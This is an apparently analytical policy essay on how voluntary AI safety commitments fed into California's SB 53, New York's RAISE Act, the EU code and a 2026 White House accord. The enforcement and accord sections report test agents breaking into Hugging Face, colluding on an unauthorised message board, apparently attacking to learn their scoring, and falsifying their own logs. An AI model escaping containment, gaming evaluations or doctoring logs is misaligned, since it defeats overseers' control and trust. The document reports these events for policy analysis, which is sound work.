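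Anthropic's rewrite is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic and the other signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The commitments allow approaches to "evolve" if the company publicly explains why, which Anthropic did. If this permission extends to the promise not to develop or deploy, any signatory can drop the most important part of the agreement by publishing its reasons.

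The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, have weakened or cancelled pledges to pause, and that some companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do. If one company pauses alone, its competitors can free-ride. Anthropic's current policy includes some promises that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These promises could work like a clause that delays a programme until enough companies have signed, but only if someone can verify what the competitors are doing.

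### What the commitments achieved

The clearest achievement is a common vocabulary. In 2023, few people outside a handful of companies discussed capability thresholds or conditions for halting deployment. By the end of 2025, twelve developers had published documents that outsiders could compare under the same nine headings, and all twelve described deployment safeguards and some form of accountability.

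Outsiders can also observe some practices that followed the commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Six of the eight White House signatories that make audio or image models help steer an industry standard for recording where content came from. Wang and colleagues do not establish that the promises caused either development, and some companies might have done the same anyway.

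There is slightly better evidence that a framework can change a company's conduct from inside. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content, and it put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025. Evaluators should look for specific actions like this, although the only account of why it happened is the company's own. Anthropic also says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months.

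The frameworks mattered most as models for legislation. California, New York and the European Union have since required large developers to publish similar documents. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had recently published fuller frameworks, which it linked to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

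## How AI commitments became law in California, New York and the European Union

Mistral broke no law when it missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework, which it had promised to meet in Seoul. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers of frontier models to publish one, and New York and the European Union have adopted similar requirements. Much of what these laws require resembles what leading companies had already promised. In both California and New York, the legislature first passed a stronger bill that the governor would not accept as written.

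### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and at least $100 million to train. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the bill's main requirements. Before training such a model, a developer had to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely. It also had to hire an independent assessor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

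The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and it would have created a state board to set auditing standards and update the list of models covered. The Seoul commitments, which companies had accepted that May, included no similar provisions.

OpenAI's leadership opposed the bill. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and some technology executives called them science fiction. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, since a developer has little control over copies of a model that others have downloaded. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) also describes complaints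 about the customer checks and about new liability for harms caused by AI.

Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024, giving a different objection. He argued that SB 1047 "could give the public a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended greater transparency and protection for whistleblowers. It also warned that transparency alone was not enough and that someone independent had to check companies' claims.

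### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, computing clusters and auditors | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | Safety protocols, security and a shutdown capability | No specific requirement |
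| Independent assessor | Every year | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used one |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Changes to scope | New state board | Annual advice to the legislature from the state's technology department |

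SB 53 mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. These requirements are close to what companies promised at Seoul. The law does not specify how strict the framework must be, but the state can fine a company for not following the one it has published. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

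Other provisions tighten companies' earlier promises. The White House commitments set no deadline for reports on new models, but SB 53 requires a company to publish its report by the time it releases the model. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

The whistleblower provisions had no equivalent in the Seoul text. They protect employees who work on safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

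A company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore drop a promise to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, from a legally binding framework much as it could from a voluntary one. Companies can also leave such promises out of the binding document, and a law that enforces whatever they write there gives them a reason to do so. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

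### Which objections the redesign met

The bill narrowed further on its way through the legislature. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. Among other things, they:

- removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million
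- cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million
- took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections

These changes, and Wiener's earlier decision to leave out some provisions of SB 1047, met most of the complaints about cost and feasibility. Anthropic supported the bill, but when the committee wrote its analysis in September 2025, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless amended. The committee noted that some groups might not have caught up with the latest changes.

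Companies still objected to a patchwork of state laws, because one state cannot resolve that problem alone. SB 53 partly addresses it by overriding local rules within California and by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports under an equivalent federal system.

SB 53 did not resolve Newsom's 2024 objection. It kept the computing threshold he had criticised and added a revenue test, so it exempts a small company with a dangerous model from more duties than SB 1047 would have. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the example of DeepSeek, whose models fell below the threshold although US government tests found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The veto message therefore does little to explain why Newsom signed SB 53. The lower burden on companies and the weaker opposition probably explain more.

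Advocates lost the independent assessor, which Governor Newsom's experts had considered necessary. Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. It prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was a legal version of the Seoul promise not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, except that a court could decide what was unreasonable. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The act also required companies to report incidents that only had the potential to cause serious harm, whereas California mostly required reports only when harm had occurred, as the San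 Francisco Public Press pointed out.

Singer and Phillips-Robins suggested in October 2025 that SB 53 might help the RAISE Act's supporters, who could now argue that New York should at least match California. New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill as a condition of signing it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing an amendment with the legislature. The amendment, which followed in early 2026, brought the act into line with California's law and removed most of the provisions that went further. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a remarkably rapid case of the "Sacramento Effect", the spread of California's rules to other states.

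New York's amendment removed the ban on releasing high-risk models and adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds. The final act contains no whistleblower protections. According to the governor's announcement, the maximum fine fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office within its financial regulator to assess large developers and report on them every year. That office could matter because California gave no agency the job of regularly checking whether companies follow their frameworks.

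### When the duties began

Sources disagree about when SB 53 took effect. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives January 2027, while KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives 1 January 2026. The KQED date is almost certainly right, because by August 2026 a state official was already judging an incident against the law's reporting threshold. The later date may come from the January 2027 deadline for several state agencies' first annual reports. Law firms' summaries give 1 January 2027 as the start date for the amended RAISE Act.

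| Law | Adopted | Main duties begin | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | June 2024 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | 2 August 2026 |

### The European code

The EU wrote binding duties first and added a voluntary code later. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and to smaller models that the European Commission's AI Office designates. The act describes the duties only broadly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent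 experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most powerful models.

The code is stricter than either state law. Its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its serious risks acceptable. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. According to CSIS, the industry complained that this went beyond the act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The code also covers harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation, that American frontier laws leave out. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical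 infrastructure to 15 days for less urgent harms.

About two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI when the European Commission published its list of signatories at the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the act's transparency and copyright requirements.

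Companies gain more from signing this code than from joining most voluntary programmes because those that decline still have the same legal duties. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, whereas other companies have to explain their own methods and convince the AI Office that those methods are adequate. The Commission has said that signatories can expect a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and the act requires it to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

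This changes the joining condition set out earlier. Companies no longer have to guess the regulatory threat *p*, because the rule already exists and applies whether or not they join. A company mainly compares the work of following the code with the work of proving compliance on its own. A developer of self-driving cars that stayed out of AV STEP would not have had to prove compliance in this way.

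A company may still have reason not to sign the code. If Meta believes that the code demands more than the act, signing would add obligations that the law doesn't impose. Meta has also published a frontier AI framework, which it can show the regulator. Its refusal to sign therefore isn't a sign that the code has failed, as long as the Commission actually examines companies that don't sign.

The Commission said that for the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they had not yet put every commitment into practice. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, order changes and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission has had these powers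 for only four months, too short a time to tell whether signing leads to gentler treatment.

Mistral's position shows one drawback of the European approach. Signatories to the code must give the AI Office their full framework, but they need to publish a summary only if that would help manage the risks. The regulator may therefore learn more than it could under the Seoul commitments, while the public learns less.

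### Enforcement in California

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED explained that the law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

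According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exception applies only to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, and outside investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The state's reading was reasonable, but a regulator could have argued that the falsification was reportable if it could show that the catastrophic risk had increased.

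At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is partly because California removed the independent audits and the public cannot see incident reports or internal-risk summaries. Outsiders can check that a company has published a framework, but they cannot easily check whether its staff follow it.

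Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He had an interest in saying so, because he wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time. But the claim is plausible, because SB 1047 would have applied before and during training and required annual audits. Those audits might not have found the flaw that the models exploited.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It proposed a narrow definition of such incidents, centred on a model that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. One reason to make this request is that a stronger law would require competitors to do what public pressure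 was already forcing OpenAI to do.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Both are much older than any AI law and apply to businesses of every kind. The caption doesn't cite SB 53.

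The complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's public statements. It alleges that the company promised to test dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, failed to follow its own internal policies, and went on testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

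If the suit succeeds, a voluntary safety promise could become enforceable in California without an AI statute, because a company that makes a specific promise and breaks it may have misled its customers. Advocates would gain a penalty that the Seoul and White House commitments lacked. But companies would have another reason to keep their promises vague, and a company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception. The public nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, since it concerns the danger itself.

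SB 53 may also face a challenge in court. xAI has sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company objects to revealing trade secrets and to the state forcing it to speak (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). A company could try similar arguments against SB 53, though that law allows companies to remove trade secrets from what they publish.

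### Did passing a modest law set the standard too low?

CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks, including six state bills, up to June 2026 and found that the strictest bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled the industry's own practice had become law. No later bill it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York required a shutdown capability. New York and California both dropped mandatory outside evaluation, and New York also dropped a proposed ban on releasing high-risk models. CSIS attributes part of this to a "lock-in effect". Once California had settled on a less controversial text, the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it.

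The cases are few, and they are not independent, because many of the same companies, experts and advocacy groups worked on several of the texts. The legislatures of California and New York also passed their stronger bills, so the obstacle in each state was the governor. A different governor might have signed California's SB 1047. Illinois is a clearer exception. CSIS reports that the state's recently approved SB 315 makes outside evaluation compulsory, the requirement that failed in California and New York.

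Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but considers it "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. Nobody systematically verifies that companies comply. The law also sets no minimum standard, so a company could state in its framework that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk and still obey the law. SB 53 does not require a company to reduce such a risk even if it finds one in a model already on sale. The group also wants federal officials to have emergency powers.

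Its argument about freezing a low standard is about Congress, which may take years to update a law even when most members agree that it should. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend SB 53 when it proves too weak. The lock-in that CSIS describes suggests that a weak text can also spread between states. But Illinois later went further than SB 53, and OpenAI asked California to expand a law it had opposed a year earlier. Neither would be likely if SB 53 had fixed the standard permanently.

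Holding out for the stronger law also had a drawback, since California had no frontier AI law for more than a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. During that time, companies could change or ignore their frameworks without legal consequence. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have advanced state policy by roughly two years. That is a good argument against the veto but a weaker one against accepting SB 53 afterwards, when the stronger bill was no longer available.

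The evidence so far supports CSIS's view of what could pass and Americans for Responsible Innovation's criticism that the resulting laws lack verification. This gap became a practical problem within eight months of SB 53 taking effect. Whether the standard stays low depends largely on whether states can still raise it. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, published in June 2026, would combine requirements like California's with a three-year block on state laws about AI development, which could stop other states from following Illinois.

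## Applying the tests to the US federal arrangements of 2026

The federal government has tried to block state AI laws without replacing them with a binding federal rule. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot normally displace a state law by itself, so the administration also needed Congress to act. In 2026 the White House proposed legislation that would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to the machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not passed it.

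In the meantime the administration adopted two voluntary arrangements, a government review of new models and an accord with six companies.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump signs the order against state AI laws |
| May 2026 | The White House cancels the signing of an order on voluntary reviews of frontier models |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order creating the reviews |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
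| August 2026 | Officials finish the framework for the reviews but do not publish it |
| September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies call for slower development |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the accord; opponents in the Senate block a bill for mandatory reviews |

### The voluntary review

Under the June order, the government can review a frontier model for up to 30 days before its public release, if the developer agrees. According to the blog post *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), which is not a strong source, the order also told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity. The order was therefore mainly a security measure, narrower than the White House commitments of 2023.

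The same post says that the White House abruptly cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May after David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, intervened. Sacks reportedly warned the president about what a voluntary review could turn into. Safety advocates usually worry that a voluntary programme will prevent a law, whereas Sacks seems to have worried that it would lead to one. The braking agreement is evidence for the advocates' worry, and the nanomaterials programme is evidence for Sacks's.

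The review has one advantage over most of the programmes described so far, because the government does the checking and does not depend on the developer for income. But the tests are classified, and officials have withheld the framework since August. Outsiders cannot reliably tell what a developer must submit or what happens after a bad result. A company deciding whether to take part can probably ask officials, but the advocates and legislators who would have to argue for making the review compulsory have much less information.

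The burden also depends on details that only the framework could settle. Thirty days is a long time for a developer whose rivals release new models every few months, but the burden is small if the company is still running its own tests then.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

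A review before public release would probably not have prevented the incident, since the harm happened while OpenAI was still testing. California's SB 53 had a similar gap, so a state official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

On the day the companies signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the break-in. According to emails seen by the newspaper, executives had pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If that account is right, staff saw the problem but could not make the company act on it.

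By then several developers were calling for a slower pace, most prominently Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company that slows down alone falls behind rivals that don't, so these calls created an opening for the government to broker a joint commitment. The agreement that followed covered oversight inside each company but did not set a common pace.

### What the six companies signed

The agreement goes by two names. Trump published it on 29 September as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, files it under the same name. Some of the press and the libertarian Cato Institute call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

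"Super intelligence" here just means AI. Trump signed a separate order on the same day making it the government's preferred term (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). That order changes official vocabulary and is easy to confuse with the accord. Its fact sheet is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

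The accord has four layers of oversight:

| Layer | What a signatory promises | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intends) | Very little until a failure harms someone outside the company |
| Internal team | To give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking or getting into systems they should not reach | Very little unless staff speak out |
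| Outside assessor | To have a third party assess the controls | The assessor's name and conclusions, if the company publishes them |
| Board committee | To have an independent committee of directors review reports on the controls | Whether the committee exists and who sits on it, at least at companies listed on a stock exchange |

The accord names no penalty or enforcer. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding".

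The layers match the failures at OpenAI. The first two would address agents that escape their test environment and staff warnings that no one acts on. But a warning has to reach someone who can stop a test, and the board committee reviews progress reports that the company prepares. If managers leave a warning out, the directors may never hear of it. Giving oversight staff and the assessor a right to go straight to the committee would easily fix that. SB 53 already requires large developers to give staff an anonymous reporting channel, which could serve the same purpose.

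### Reactions

The signatories presented the accord as a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this is a start", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that developers were "moving together as one" and saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Amodei was more guarded, saying that AI carries "very real risks" and that how to deal with them was still under discussion.

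The administration treated the accord as a substitute for regulation. The vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard to bring in somebody from outside to examine such complex models, although the accord relies on outside assessors. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public about what they do.

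Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Critics wanted law. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) argues more generally that "soft law was never meant to be a permanent solution". It warns against a decade of voluntary commitments that ends without enforceable accountability, which is a criticism of how long such programmes last, not of starting with one.

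The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI developers, appeared two days after the signing. Meta created the board to review its content decisions, so the board's members have experience overseeing the company that set it up. They also have some interest in promoting this kind of oversight.

In Cato's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

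The most practical complaint came from the assurance industry. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The companies promised independent assessments, but nobody defined who is qualified to carry them out. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from a rule that favoured accredited assessors. Her point still holds, since carmakers and transport unions, which have opposite interests, both made it about AV STEP.

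### Why companies signed

This case differs from AV STEP because companies signed and their chief executives defended the result in public. Most of the dissatisfaction comes from advocates.

Fear of a federal law probably doesn't explain the signatures. Trump opposed legislation, Congress was at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI. The Senate also failed to advance the bill for mandatory reviews.

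AI companies also faced pressure from states and courts. SB 53 was already in force, New York's law was due to follow in January 2027, and a legal group had filed a class action against OpenAI over the break-in. The plaintiffs allege a breach of California's computer fraud law and cite SB 53 in arguing that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering. An accord with the president cannot remove these risks, but it may help a company persuade customers, investors and perhaps judges that it takes safety seriously, and may strengthen the case for replacing state laws with a lighter federal one.

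The low burden probably mattered more than either. All six signatories had already published frontier AI frameworks, though xAI's was only a draft when the Seoul deadline passed. Several had let outsiders test their models. Much of the accord described work the signatories were already doing or had promised to do. They also did not have to satisfy an agency before joining, as an applicant to AV STEP would have.

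Under the joining condition, a weak threat can still produce a full list of signatures. In the earlier illustration, a binding rule demands a safety effort of 10 and the cost is the square of the effort. Suppose a company already makes an effort of 3 for its own reasons and sees a 5 per cent chance of a federal rule. The rule would add 91 to its costs (100 minus the 9 it already spends), so removing that chance is worth about 4.6. If a voluntary programme asks only for an effort of 3, the participation burden is the only added cost of signing. The company joins as long as that burden is less than 4.6 plus whatever benefit it expects.

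If the programme asks for an effort of 5, the extra cost is 16. The company then needs a participation benefit that exceeds the burden by about 11.5, and publicity from a White House appearance may not provide that much.

Under the same numbers, advocates can dislike an agreement that every invited company accepts. Without the programme, they expect an effort of 10 with a probability of 5 per cent and an effort of 3 otherwise, an average of 3.35. A programme that fixes the effort at 3 and ends the chance of a law leaves them slightly worse off. With no net burden, companies would accept an effort of up to about 3.7, so both sides can accept only a narrow range, from 3.35 to about 3.7. If the net burden were more than about 2.3, no level of effort would be acceptable to both.

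All these figures are invented, and the accord may not affect the chance of a law. If it doesn't, advocates lose nothing by it. The result does depend on whether the accord's terms go beyond what the companies were already doing, which an observer can investigate.

### What would show a change in conduct

Six signatories are enough to matter because they include the developers of the strongest public models. But Microsoft and Amazon, which published frameworks after the Seoul summit, are not among them, and neither are the leading Chinese developers. These absences matter more than they did for industrial chemicals, because one careless company can cause the hazard.

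The signatories' duties are procedural, and terms such as "robust internal controls" are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept its promise. An evaluator could still make some progress by asking each company what its controls were on 28 September 2026, what it changed afterwards, when its oversight staff last stopped or delayed a test, and what the assessor was allowed to see. A company that has never stopped a test may have had no reason to, but one that has never given its staff the power to stop a test has not kept the promise in any useful sense.

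Anthropic's training delay shows how hard it is to give the accord credit. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. An evaluator should look for sacrifices like this. But Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace before the accord, and none of the four layers required a delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, roughly what the free-rider argument predicts for a company acting alone.

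### The missing definition of an assessor

The outside assessor is the accord's most important layer because it is the only one that doesn't depend on the company's employees or on directors who rely on its reports. Without an agreed definition of an outside assessor, a signatory could hire a specialist research organisation with full access to its systems or a consultancy that only reads its policies, and call either one's work an independent assessment.

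In November 2026 METR published an assessment, based on Anthropic's internal data, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outside assessor thus corrected the company's account of itself, which self-reporting could not have done. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

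That reason may well be sound, but a company could give it for hiding almost anything. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, had already asked in October whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation would create meaningful oversight. The usual solution is to publish a summary and send the full report to a public agency, but under the accord no agency receives the full report.

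A qualified-assessor rule would not need legislation. The six companies could agree on required skills, disqualifying conflicts of interest, and minimum access to records and staff. Paying assessors from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would also help. Companies would probably resist random assignment, because an assessor of frontier models sees valuable secrets. They could instead choose from a short list controlled by someone else.

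### Routes from the accord into law

No one is responsible for declaring that the accord has failed, so a signatory can fall short without triggering any response, much as Mistral did under the Seoul commitments.

The accord could still contribute to a law. Six leading developers have accepted in principle that an outsider should assess their controls. That makes it harder for them to tell legislators that outside assessment is unworkable, an argument that mattered when California and New York dropped the requirement. Illinois has already made outside evaluation compulsory, and other states that wanted to follow could cite the companies' promise to the president.

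Companies can also use the same promise to argue against binding rules. The carmakers' association cited its voluntary braking agreement when it fought NHTSA's 2024 standard, and opponents of an AI bill can argue that the accord deserves time to work. Which argument wins will depend partly on whether legislators get to read any assessments.

A court might act on the accord before a legislature does. California's suit against OpenAI relies heavily on the company's public statements about testing under strict control. The state could not have used the accord as evidence of what OpenAI had promised in July, because the company had not yet signed it. If a signatory has a similar failure in 2027, the accord will be part of the record. That would give a "morally binding" promise some legal weight, but only after the harm, and vague wording will make the promise harder to enforce.

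### Rival proposals in December 2026

In early December the accord was just over two months old and still voluntary. Trump had softened his tone on regulation a little. He said in early November that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". This suggests that companies still have little reason to fear a federal rule while he is in office.

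Trump had also announced a federal task force on AI in October, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The accord predates the task force by five days and gives it no role. The task force could in principle receive assessors' full reports, but a body run by the intelligence services would be unlikely to publish findings.

Another proposal is an industry standards body, which could define who counts as a qualified assessor and keep a list of them, filling the gap that Desai describes. But the US nuclear industry's institute had a regulator ready to act on its findings, and frontier AI has no regulator with comparable powers. A standards body would therefore work better alongside a law than as a replacement for one.

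According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, raise those limits over time, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. This is much closer to the September calls than the accord is. The plan needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI suggested one based on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that such a measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, but he offered to collaborate. This dispute is useful to have early because a numerical limit is only as good as the quantity it measures, as the gaps in the 33/50 programme's count of waste showed.

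Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, published on 2 December, that Congress has to act itself rather than leave AI safety to companies and states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. States can require frameworks and reports, but they have little authority in either field.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, so the compact may delay a binding rule in Britain even if it succeeds internationally.

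A compact's prospects depend heavily on Washington and Beijing. Around the time he announced the accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A compact could still set common rules for outside assessment without a deal between the two. But all six signatories of the accord are American, and they have already promised Trump a version of the compact that no one enforces.
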